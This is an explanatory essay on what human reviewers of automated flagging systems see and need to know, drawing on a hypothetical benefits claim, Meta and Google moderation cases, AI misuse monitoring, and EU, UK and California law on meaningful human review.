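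People may also have few chances to improve on a good system. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and combining human and AI judgments raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. The Wharton summary recommends paying explicitly for oversight and using AI with predictable weaknesses, so that people know where to look for errors.

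Dana's queue has the opposite problem, because wrong flags are so common that a bored reviewer might start approving every claim. The agency could make matters worse with badly chosen bonuses. A bonus for money saved would encourage reviewers to refuse honest claims, and a bonus for every override would encourage them to pay fraudulent ones. The agency could more safely reward correct decisions on a mix of honest and fraudulent test claims whose answers it already knows.

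### Dana's claim in five stages

An agency could combine the more promising designs in a screen like this one.

| Stage | What the reviewer sees | What the system records |
|---|---|---|
| 1. File | The claim form, payslip and bank statement, with a note: "About one claim in seven in this queue breaks a rule. Some claims are random checks." | The reviewer's estimate of the chance of a violation, and the time taken |
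| 2. Facts to check | "£550 from E. Price, not on the form. The payslip matches the declared £900. The sender has the claimant's surname." | A new estimate, the documents opened, and an innocent explanation that the reviewer could check |
| 3. Question | A draft message: "Who is E. Price, and what was the £550 for?" | Dana's answer and any proof she sends |
| 4. Decision | Everything so far | Pay or refuse, and the fact that settled it |
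| 5. Verdict and reason | "High risk: 0.31. Main factor: deposits above declared wages." | Whether the reviewer thinks the reason was sound, and any request to reopen the decision |

The reviewer gives an estimate in the first stage because the radiologists so rarely changed their answers. A reviewer may find it easier to move from "30%" to "10%" than to reverse a written "refuse". The note gives the precision of the whole queue, so the reviewer doesn't have to guess how often its cases break a rule. With 650 control cases added to the 5,850 flagged claims, about 14% of the queue would break a rule. If the system had deferred on Dana's claim instead of flagging it, the note could add that the system was unable to decide.

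The second stage gives facts on both sides and leaves out the theory of a second job. It also includes facts that the reviewer could not find in the file, such as a bank account shared by 40 requests. Control cases need a list of facts too, because an empty box would reveal that they are controls. The innocent explanation is a mild form of cognitive forcing, and in Dana's case it leads directly to the question about E. Price.

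Suppose Dana replies that the money was a loan repayment from her sister and sends the messages in which they agreed to the loan. The reviewer pays the claim and only then sees the system's verdict, so it can't influence the decision. The reviewer marks the reason as unsound and adds "loan between relatives" for the staff who maintain the model. If reviewers often ask to reopen decisions at this stage, the second stage is probably leaving out something they need.

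The agency might allow three minutes for the file and one each for the facts, the decision and the verdict, for the same total of six minutes as before. Questions to claimants would add to that. If three claims in ten needed a question, at four minutes each, the queue would take another 117 hours. The parts of this screen come from experiments involving dogs, meals, houses and Wikipedia, so the agency would have to test the whole sequence on its own reviewers.

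### Planting wrong flags

An agency can test whether reviewers catch wrong flags by planting some. It could take old claims that investigators have checked thoroughly and found to be honest, change the names and dates, and put them in the queue with a believable but mistaken reason for the flag. It also needs to plant claims that do break a rule, since otherwise a reviewer could catch every wrong flag by approving everything. When a reviewer sends a question about a planted claim, the system should intercept it and return a prepared answer, so that no real claimant receives a letter.

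The agency can then calculate two rates:

Wrong flags caught = planted honest claims paid ÷ all planted honest claims

Correct flags upheld = planted bad claims refused ÷ all planted bad claims

Shi and colleagues likewise measure accuracy separately for questions the model got wrong and questions it got right. To compare the staged screen with one that shows the verdict immediately, the agency should assign claims to the two screens at random. If reviewers catch 90% of wrong flags with one screen and 80% with the other, the agency would need about 200 planted honest claims per screen to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It would need about 700 per screen to detect a difference between 90% and 85%, and somewhat more in either case if a few reviewers handled most of the claims. At six minutes each, the 400 claims in the first comparison would take 40 hours to review.

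The estimates from the first two stages help show where a mistake began. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues point out that someone who gives the same wrong answer as a model may have reached it independently. They describe a method that records people's judgments before and after they see the model's answer, then counts how often they correct a wrong judgment when the model is right and how often they keep a right one when the model is wrong. Dana's agency could do the same with its list of facts. If a reviewer puts the chance of a violation at 10% after reading a planted honest claim and at 70% after reading the list, the list misled them. If their estimate was already 70% before they read the list, they misread the file, and a different list may not help.

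Planted claims have to be more realistic than some of the Houston laboratory's test cases were, because reviewers who recognise a test will probably take more care over it. The agency could occasionally ask reviewers which claims they think are tests, and exclude from the results any planted claims that they identify more often than chance would explain.

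## What do platforms and AI companies show their own reviewers?

Large platforms publish little about what their moderators see. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says reviewers see the post and sometimes extra context, but doesn't say whether they see the software's assessment. More is known about one of Google's checks, because two fathers lost their accounts over medical photographs of their children. AI companies have an extra reason to show reviewers less, because checking for misuse can mean reading private conversations.

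### What Meta's moderators see

Meta says its software removes most violating content before anyone reports it. People review posts that are harder for the software to judge, for example because the language is complex or an image's meaning depends on its context. Many of these escalations are deferrals. Meta's *How review teams work* gives the example of a post that might be bullying, where the answer can depend on how the people involved know each other. The software sends the post to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, who can pass it on to specialists.

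Meta's reviewers work through a queue one post at a time. Sometimes they see only the post, and sometimes Meta adds information, such as an explanation that some people use a slur about themselves with pride. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) also mentioned comments on the reported post. According to Meta's description of how it trains reviewers, the review tool also highlights slurs and the names of dangerous organisations, and explains certain words in pop-up notes. The highlighting resembles the tags that saved Snapchat's moderators time, although Meta describes it as marking words, not showing how a post breaks a rule.

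Meta has disclosed more about how it reviews whole accounts. It told the Oversight Board, which it set up to rule on its moderation decisions, what reviewers look at when a user reports an account (Oversight Board, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, 2026).

| Information | Review of a post | Review of a reported account |
|---|---|---|
| The content | The post | Profile picture, name and a limited number of recent posts |
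| Surrounding context | Added "when necessary" | Not disclosed |
| Earlier decisions | Not disclosed | Strike history (a record of past violations) |
| The rule the software suspects | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| The software's score | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| The user's written appeal | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Meta may hide some of this to prevent bias, as DWP does, but it doesn't mention doing so when it describes its review teams and their tools. Reviewers could often guess the suspected rule anyway, because Facebook said in 2018 that reports went to teams trained in the relevant policy.

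A priority score can determine whether reviewers see a case at all, even if they never see the score. An Oversight Board decision, reproduced in the digital rights law database CYRILLA, concerns a post that Meta had removed. Meta has a queue for rechecking removals that may have been mistakes, but nobody rechecked this one. Its priority score was lower than those of other posts in the queue, and in mid-2022 Meta had fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers for that work.

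Reviewers can also make mistakes when the post itself provides the context. In August 2021, a Facebook user posted a piece of Indigenous art to raise awareness of unmarked graves at a former residential school for Indigenous children. The post gave the work's title, "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man", and described what it depicted. Facebook's software flagged the post as possible hate speech, a reviewer removed it the next day, and a second reviewer upheld the removal on appeal, according to KVIA, a Texas television station. Meta called the removal an "enforcement error" after the Oversight Board took up the case. If the second reviewer knew about the first decision, the appeal was not an independent check. If not, two people independently misjudged the same post, and more context might not have helped either of them.

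### The Oversight Board's ruling on account bans

In June 2026 the Board ruled for the first time on a permanent account ban. Meta had banned an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers, who had twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Board agreed with the ban but criticised how Meta had reached it.

The journalist had to complain through Meta employees she knew. After her first complaint, staff removed a different post, which contained a sexual insult, and gave the account a strike. They found the threats and banned the account only after she complained again. The ruling doesn't describe what staff were shown the first time. If they were shown only the insulting post, they could have judged it correctly and still missed the threats.

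The limit on recent posts could cause the same problem. If an account posts five times a day and a reviewer sees the latest 20 posts, those posts cover only four days. A threat from last week would not appear unless it had already led to a strike.

Even with the full history, reviewers would need to know how to weigh it. Meta told the Oversight Board that it decides case by case whether a safety risk is serious enough for an immediate ban, using factors such as "user behavior and recent activity". The Board found this too vague because two reviewers with the same information could reach different decisions for no good reason. For example, Meta had already restricted this account ten times, which one reviewer could treat as a strong argument for a ban and another as background. The Board wants a more specific framework that still leaves room for judgment, because very detailed rules could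 make reviewers judge mechanically and miss signs of danger. It thinks the lack of such a framework may explain why Meta failed to act on the threats sooner.

The Board received more than 750 eligible public comments, largely from users who didn't understand why they had lost their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material when they had posted nothing like it. Some said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. These are allegations, and the Board calls many of the experiences anecdotal.

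The Board nevertheless concluded that an appeal is ineffective if the company runs the same case through the same automated process with the same inputs. It wants users to be able to explain in writing why a decision is wrong. That explanation would give the reviewer information the software did not have the first time. The Board also wants companies to prioritise human review of borderline cases. Because the case was a pilot, the Board offered these as principles for the whole industry and made no formal recommendations to Meta.

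### A father's medical photographs

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed a painful swelling in his toddler's groin to track how it developed. His wife called a nurse, who asked the family to send pictures before a video appointment. The father's phone backed up the pictures to Google, whose software flagged them as possible child sexual abuse. Google disabled his account two days after he took the photographs, according to The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022). The father, whom the newspaper calls Mark, lost his emails, contacts, photos and phone number.

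Human moderators at Google had confirmed the flag, judging that the photographs broke Google's rules, according to a later Times article quoted in Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices*. Google had consulted paediatricians so that reviewers would understand conditions that might appear in medical photographs. But reviewers are not doctors, and Google does not bring medical experts into every case, according to PhoneArena's *Man cleared by cops after taking medical photo of his kid*.

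Google's head of child safety operations told the Times that reviewers had not detected a rash or redness in Mark's photographs. The absence of these symptoms was weak evidence against him, because he had photographed the area to show swelling. The photographs also couldn't show that a nurse had asked the family to send pictures. A reviewer who saw only the photographs could follow the training carefully and still confirm a wrong flag.

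Mark explained the infection when he appealed, but Google rejected the appeal a few days later without giving a reason. The police, who had obtained the contents of his account with a search warrant, decided that no crime had occurred. He appealed again with the police report, and Google rejected that appeal too. It isn't known whether the people who handled the appeals read his explanation or how they weighed it, so a lack of context explains the first decision better than the later ones.

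Google also searched more of Mark's account and found a video from six months earlier of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which it considered problematic too. Mark couldn't remember the video but thought it was probably an innocent family moment. Reviewers who already suspected him may have been quicker to see it as abuse, though the Times article doesn't establish this.

A father in Houston went through much the same thing that week. He showed a detective his messages with the paediatrician and the police quickly cleared him, but he didn't get his account back either. Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child abuse material in 2021, and nobody outside the company knows how many of those decisions were wrong. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticised Google's "failed human review process" and thinks there could be hundreds or thousands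 of similar mistakes.

Google has since said it would let users submit more context when they appeal. A member of its child safety team reviews each appeal, according to Google's *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*. Google says it may also examine surrounding content and other signals from the account once it has identified abuse material.

But users can't supply the right context if they don't know what Google flagged. According to *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (2023), Kashmir Hill of the Times described a mother in Colorado who needed weeks to find out that her nine-year-old had uploaded a video of himself from her old phone.

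Users still report wrong flags. One user complains in a PiunikaWeb article (2026) that Google rejected an appeal in ten minutes, although the company says reviews take up to two days. A freelancer recovered an account within 24 hours of a second appeal and thought that asking for a human specialist had helped. Neither story proves that software decided the first appeal, because a person can also reject one in ten minutes.

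### Reasons to show reviewers less

The evidence that could clear someone like Mark is often private. The police had asked for his searches, location history, messages, documents, photos and videos. If Google's reviewers had all of that for every flagged photograph, they might confirm fewer wrong flags, but they would also see the private information of many innocent people. EFF objects that Google employees looked through Mark's whole collection of family photographs.

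A company can reduce this conflict by letting the user choose what to share. A reviewer would have learned more from the Houston father's messages with the paediatrician than from years of family photographs. This approach works only if the company tells the user what it flagged and a person reads the reply. A guilty user could also invent an excuse, so the reviewer needs something that can be checked, such as a message from a clinic.

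Companies also limit what reviewers see to protect them. Meta lets reviewers blur distressing images and remove the colour, although an Australian study has questioned whether this helps, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026). These settings can hide evidence. For example, a reviewer looking for redness in a medical photograph would need to turn the colour back on.

### Summaries and written reasoning

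AI companies face the same conflict when they look for misuse of their models, because people discuss their health, work and relationships with chatbots. In 2025 Anthropic described a method called hierarchical summarisation, which it developed to monitor how people used Claude to operate computers. A language model summarises each interaction, then summarises those summaries into an overview. This can reveal harm that no single interaction would show, such as 10,000 advertisement clicks from one account, which may be fraud.

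The method also reduces reading time. Suppose an account has 200 conversations of 1,500 words each. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer would need 20 hours to read them all, 32 minutes to read a 40-word summary of each, and less than a minute to read a single 150-word overview.

In an invented example, the overview reads, "The user repeatedly asked about lethal doses of common medicines." This is accurate and keeps the subject and the pattern. But in one of the 200 conversations, the user mentioned that she was preparing a poisoning guide for a hospital's emergency staff. The summary of that conversation might include this, but the overview could easily drop it, and a reviewer who sees only the overview can't know that anything is missing. Conversely, if someone disguises requests for real poisons as research for a crime novel, the overview may mention only the novel.

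Summaries protect privacy by leaving out details such as names, employers and illnesses, but those details may be what clears the user. In the example, the user's hospital job helps to identify her but also explains her questions. A company could show reviewers the summary first and require them to read the relevant conversations before banning anyone. Most users' conversations would then stay unread, and nobody would be banned because the summary left out a detail.

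OpenAI has released gpt-oss-safeguard, a tool that takes a developer's written policy and a piece of content and returns a classification with its reasoning. Suppose the policy bans "instructions for poisoning people" and the model flags a user's questions because "lethal doses could be used to poison someone". A reviewer can see that the model treated a question about doses as a request for instructions, which a label such as "violates the rule" would not show.

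The reasoning might still leave out what drove the classification, and it gives only the case for that classification. Snapchat's moderators gained nothing from seeing the text of a rule they already knew, so the reasoning is more likely to help if it quotes the words in the conversation that the model flagged as breaking the policy. OpenAI released the tool for other developers, so the release doesn't show what OpenAI's own reviewers see.

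### Fewer people at Meta

In March 2026 Meta said it would rely more on advanced AI for moderation and less on outside firms. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) lists Accenture among these firms. Meta didn't say how many contractors it would cut, according to Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review. For some types of content, the models were expected to handle nine in ten moderation tasks by the end of the year.

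It is unclear how much people still decide when a user appeals a ban. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says expert teams make the final decision on these appeals. But *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on New York Times reporting, says Meta gave AI more power over both bans and appeals and later laid off people who did that work. One couple lost the accounts they used for an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta rejected their appeal a week later and told them they could not ask for another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

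Both accounts could be accurate, because a "final decision" might come from someone who has read the whole file or from someone who approves the software's recommendation in a few seconds. Meta doesn't say in its description what the expert sees.

Meta disputes that AI has made moderation worse. Its spokesman, Daniel Roberts, told the Times that the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He also said Meta's older tools, not the new ones, had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about.

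Constantin reports the 13% figure without an error rate or a definition of a mistake. If people make 5,000 mistakes in 100,000 decisions, an AI that makes 13% fewer would make 4,350. If it also handles 20% more cases because it is cheaper, it would make 5,220 mistakes, more than before, even though each decision is more reliable. The figure also doesn't separate wrongful bans from missed violations, so a system could make fewer mistakes overall and still ban more innocent people.

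The comparison is fair only if people and AI judge the same kinds of cases. Suppose reviewers make mistakes in 2% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones. If nine in ten of their cases are easy, their overall error rate is 4.8%. If AI then takes over all the easy cases, the reviewers' error rate rises to 30%, even though they are as careful as before. Meta says it compares each AI system with its most experienced reviewers before using it, which could avoid this problem if both judge the same cases.

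The remaining reviewers would also need more time and context per case, since they would mostly see the hard ones. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law argues in *Algorithmic gatekeepers* for using language models to support human moderators instead of replacing them. That would keep people involved, but if support means a written verdict on every post, it could also influence the moderators' decisions.

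In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Oversight Board leaders Aswad, Carozza and colleagues cautiously welcomed Meta's plan in March because better AI could reduce wrongful removals and spare reviewers from harmful material. They also warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm and coded language, and urged Meta to publish its test results.

In October the Oversight Board began research on how platforms should use language models for moderation, including when cases should go to a person. The research will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new system, according to the Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board may therefore learn what reviewers see in that system before the public does.

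## What must a reviewer know for the law to count the review as real?

EU law strictly limits decisions that a computer makes alone, but an organisation can avoid those limits by genuinely involving a person. Regulators and courts therefore have to define genuine involvement. They agree that a reviewer needs the power to overrule the system, but they have not agreed on whether the reviewer must know why it flagged the case.

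### More than a signature

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions include explicit consent or a law that allows the decision and has suitable safeguards. Dana's agency would need an exception to let the system refuse her claim by itself, but not if a caseworker refused it. The agency therefore has an incentive to add a caseworker, whether or not that person does anything useful.

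Europe's data protection authorities insist in joint guidelines, quoted in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), that "any oversight of the decision is meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) applied similar reasoning to Schufa, a German credit-scoring company. According to the summary in Eerste Kamer (2025), a Dutch Senate document, the court ruled that a decision counts as automated if it depends mainly on a computer-generated probability, even when a person makes the final choice.

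### What the Dutch authority expects reviewers to understand

The Dutch data protection authority took the most demanding position in October 2024, after the finance ministry asked about software that selects tax returns and benefit applications for checks. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) treats the selection itself as an automated decision. The reviewer steps in after that decision but before its consequences, and so has to judge whether the system was right to select this person. The authority says this requires knowing how the selection rule works and how it influences the final decision.

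One of its examples is an assumption that first-time homeowners often make mistakes on their tax returns. The reviewer must at least check whether the assumption holds for the taxpayer under review. The authority doesn't accept a review as meaningful if the reviewer doesn't know precisely how the rule works. Dana's reviewer would also need to know that the system treats extra deposits as a sign of undeclared wages. The Dutch childcare reviews would probably not have met this standard, because the reviewers didn't know why the system had selected a case.

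The authority doesn't object if a reviewer who knows the rule finds a different mistake, because the correction then follows from the facts. It also doesn't normally regard a few extra questions or a longer wait as a significant effect. But it expects the agency to tell people why the system selected them by the time the agency announces its decision. An agency may give a vaguer reason to protect its fraud checks only if a law allows this, and the authority knew of no Dutch law that did.

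The advice isn't binding on courts, but ministers repeated its conditions in a July 2025 answer to parliament, published by the Tweede Kamer. A month later, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025) urged the tax authority to plan how it would test its selection tools against Article 22.

The authority's general guidance is less strict. Its March 2025 consultation version says reviewers need at least a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results. Suggested training topics include which inputs matter most, how the result changes when an input changes, which groups the algorithm may flag more often, and how often it makes mistakes. If one person can't master both the subject and the algorithm, a team can share the work.

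Someone could learn all of this about the system and still not know why it flagged Dana. The guidance suggests showing the factors behind a score on the screen, because a score of 0.5 means little on its own. But it warns that a red score or the words "potential fraudster" can sway a reviewer who sees them first. Some of its suggestions resemble blind review, such as having reviewers decide some cases without the algorithm and mixing in randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select.

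Reviewers also need time and the freedom to disagree. The guidance describes Polish employment offices where a handbook told staff that the system recorded every change they made. The staff feared punishment for mistakes and rarely overrode the algorithm.

The authority published the final guidance on 23 July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* lists its main requirements: reviewers should understand AI well enough for the task, consider facts beyond the algorithm's inputs, and have a manageable workload and real authority to override. A review can meet all of these requirements without the reviewer seeing a reason for each flag. That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 advice, unless the agency's training explains the selection rule clearly enough for reviewers to work out why it picked a case.

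### When nobody can learn why a program produced a match

The CJEU connected human review to reasons in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about an EU directive under which a national unit runs air passengers' booking data through software. The software compares the data with databases or preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A member of staff must review each match before the unit passes it to the police or another authority.

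The Court ruled that "pre-determined" criteria rule out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It added that such technology is opaque, so it might be impossible to understand why a program produced a match. Human review could then become redundant, and passengers could lose an effective way to challenge the match as discriminatory.

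The judgment also requires each unit to give its staff clear, objective criteria for checking whether a match points to someone who may really be involved in such crimes, and whether the process discriminates. The unit must keep records of its reviews. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's conclusion.

Passengers don't necessarily have a right to see the criteria while the authorities are still handling the case. But they must be able to understand how the criteria work well enough to decide whether to go to court. If they do, the court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless this would threaten state security.

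A model that never changes can be just as opaque as a self-learning one, but Dana's agency could argue that the Court's judgment doesn't apply to its system. The Court was interpreting a directive on passenger data, and a model that changes only when staff retrain it isn't self-learning in the Court's sense. In its 2024 advice, which cites the judgment, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens takes a broader view. It says agencies can't use a selection rule whose criteria nobody can properly test, such as the weights in a neural network, because the people selected could lose the chance to prove discrimination.

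Under the Court's reasoning, reviewers must be able to find out why a passenger's data produced a match. They don't have to read the reason first, so a unit could still ask its staff to form their own view of the data before showing them which criterion was matched.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal focused more on what reviewers had done than on what they knew. On 4 April 2023 it ruled on the cases of four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said its software had used dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and that two members of its risk team had made the final decision. Uber's protocols required the team to analyse other facts, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati.

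In 2021 a lower court accepted Uber's description of this process as proof of meaningful human intervention. De Clercq, another law firm, reports that two employees had to agree before Uber could deactivate an account. The appeal court wanted evidence, and according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber hadn't shown that the team in Kraków did much more than a "purely symbolic act". Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and then decided what to do based on that conversation.

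The court found that Uber had deactivated three of the four accounts by automated means alone. In the fourth case, Uber had interviewed the driver first, which made it plausible that a person had really intervened. Uber had also told this driver what the alleged fraud was, while its messages to the others gave no details.

An interview is imperfect proof of a real review, since a reviewer can hold one with no intention of changing the outcome. But it gives the driver a chance to supply facts the software didn't have, and a reviewer who doesn't know what the software found will struggle to hold a useful one. Dana's reviewer could ask about the £550 deposit only after noticing it or learning of it from the flag.

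The court also rejected Uber's claim that trade secrets entitled it to withhold all information about its automated decisions. So a company can't assume trade secrecy will excuse it from explaining how its fraud checks work, even if it may withhold some details.

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824.99 million over other deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's system had temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently blocked some whose ratings stayed low. Uber has appealed, and no court has issued a final ruling. The company told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver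 suspensions*).

The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), so the fine doesn't help to define a good review. But it shows that the timing of a review matters. If the software immediately blocks a driver's account, the driver loses income before any reviewer opens the file, and even an excellent review a week later can't undo that week without income.

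### Newer laws

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Overseers must also be aware of automation bias. The article doesn't explicitly require the system to show a reason for every flag. The Act originally scheduled these duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

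The Platform Work Directive covers companies such as Uber and food delivery firms. The people who oversee their automated systems must have competence, training, the authority to override decisions, and protection from punishment for using it. A person must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the company must give the worker written reasons. The directive doesn't list what the reviewer must know about a flag, but someone has to know enough to write those reasons. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

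Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, but the Act doesn't list what a reviewer has to know. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, gave more detail in its 2020 guidance on AI, which it placed under review after the Act passed. It expects reviewers to weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider all the available data and have the authority to disagree.

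California's privacy regulations have the most concise definition of human involvement. A person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret and use the system's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The reviewer must therefore understand the output, but not necessarily why the system produced it. Businesses that already use such systems for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

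### Would the British blind design pass?

DWP is subject only to British law, so applying most of these tests to its advances model is hypothetical. The verdicts in the table are my own reading of each standard.

| Standard | What the reviewer needs | Would blind review pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch authority's 2024 advice | Knowledge of how the selection rule works | No |
| *Ligue des droits humains* | A way to learn the reason for a match and check for discrimination | Probably not |
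| Amsterdam ruling on Uber | Evidence of a real investigation | Probably, with good records |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Understanding of the system and its output | Only if other staff oversee the model |
| Platform Work Directive | Competence, training and authority | Probably |
| UK Act of 2025 | Meaningful involvement | Probably |
| California's regulations | Ability to interpret the output, analysis of it, and authority | Not on a literal reading |

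The best legal argument for blind review is that reviewers can't rubber-stamp a score they can't see. The problem in the Schufa case was that the final decision depended mainly on the score, and that can't happen if DWP's reviewers really decide from the file alone. DWP also has figures showing that reviewers often disagree with the model about older claimants, while Uber had no comparable evidence.

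But a blind reviewer can't judge whether the model was right to select someone and delay their payment. The Dutch consultation text gives DWP a partial answer. It says that a reviewer without insight into the algorithm would essentially have to redo the whole assessment. DWP asks its reviewers to do that, so they can still decide whether Dana should get her money.

That gap may matter little legally for a single request, because the typical delay is one day and the Dutch authority would probably not count that as a significant effect. The gap matters more if the model repeatedly selects the same people, since each new reviewer would see an ordinary request and have no reason to suspect a pattern.

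California's definition was written to stop reviewers from copying the system, and it doesn't deal well with blind reviewers, who never see the system's output. Because they don't analyse that output, their review seems to fail even if they spend an hour on the file. A business could reply that the rules don't apply because it used the output only to choose which file to open, not to make the decision.

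Under the AI Act, an agency could have one group of staff review cases blind while another sees the scores and reasons, monitors the model and has the power to stop it. This division resembles the team approach in the Dutch guidance. It would satisfy Article 14 only if the second group could act in time to help the people affected.

DWP could meet more of these standards by teaching reviewers what kinds of information the model uses and by showing them the reason for each flag only after they have decided, as in the five-stage screen for Dana's claim. The training would make it easier for reviewers to guess which requests the model had flagged, so control cases would matter more.

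### The case against relying on review

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and found two problems. People often can't do the oversight the policies expect. The policies also make it easier for governments to adopt faulty tools, because an official's presence makes a tool look safe and lets the agency blame that official when the tool fails.

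If Green is right, a clearer legal definition of meaningful review could make things worse. Dana's agency could train its reviewers, give them authority, show them reasons and pass every test in the table, and they might still uphold most wrong flags. Many of the clinicians who saw heatmaps from a biased model had the competence and authority to reject its advice, but their accuracy still fell.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens acknowledges the danger in its consultation text, which cites a warning by Green and another researcher, Ben Wagner, that human intervention can become a "band-aid" on an already broken process. The text adds that a long list of questions about review can distract an organisation from asking whether it should use the algorithm at all.

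Green's first claim is too broad if it means that reviewers can never correct a system. Good records and years of experience helped the Allegheny hotline staff investigate many families whose scores were wrongly low. But a law that merely requires a person to be present provides neither. Green would have agencies justify using an algorithm, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before they adopt the tool.

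In 2026 Amnesty International argued against risk profiling itself. Better review can't fully answer that objection, because a person is already under suspicion by the time a reviewer opens the file. In its 2024 advice, the Dutch authority acknowledges that profiling creates a risk of injustice, because it applies a general assumption to someone without first establishing that it is true of them. But the authority considers automated risk selection indispensable to much of government, and thinks an informed reviewer removes the risk by checking the assumption.

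That check can prevent a wrong refusal, but people still lose the time they spend proving their innocence. Dana's system flags 4,950 of 99,000 honest claims a year. Suppose each honest claim comes from a different person and the same people claim every year for ten years. If the flags fell at random, about 39,700 honest people would face at least one check, most of them only once. If the system relied on something that rarely changes, such as single parenthood, the same 4,950 people could face ten checks each. Even if a reviewer rightly paid every one of those claims, the same families would still bear the burden of being checked every year.

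The authority's answer, in principle, is that if a rule repeatedly exposes the same people to checks and corrections, the effect can become significant enough for Article 22 to apply, and the agency should then change the rule. This would limit profiling but not end it. If the agency ended profiling and picked 5,850 claims at random instead, reviewers would see fewer than 60 violations, compared with 900 among the flagged claims. Whether to accept that drop in order to treat honest claimants equally is a political choice that improving the reviewer's screen cannot settle.

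### Making an agency prove that its reviews work

Defenders of human review can accept much of Green's criticism if the law stops presuming that review works and makes organisations prove it. The Amsterdam court moved in this direction when it refused to take Uber's protocols as proof of what its staff did. The Dutch consultation text suggests a form of mystery shopping, in which the organisation feeds reviewers misleading data or wrong outputs to see whether they notice. It also suggests tracking how often reviewers override the system, but only as a starting point.

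An agency can't tell whether an override rate is healthy unless it knows how many flags are wrong. In the earlier example, the reviewer who adopts 30% of verdicts unexamined still overrides 54% of the flags in Dana's queue, which could look like healthy independence. The blind reviewer overrides 78% and wrongly refuses far fewer honest claims. Planted claims would be a more direct test.

A regulator could permit the system's use only if the results meet a set standard. Suppose it required reviewers to catch at least 85% of planted wrong flags. If they caught only 63%, as the reviewer who adopts 30% of verdicts would, the agency would have to stop refusing flagged claims until it improved the screen, the training or the model. The regulator would also need to set a minimum catch rate for planted violations and a limit on how often the system could select the same honest people.

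None of the laws in the table sets such a minimum. The EDPS checklist lets EU institutions rate their own oversight and find gaps, but it states that it isn't a formal test of compliance, so an institution could score badly on it and keep using the system.
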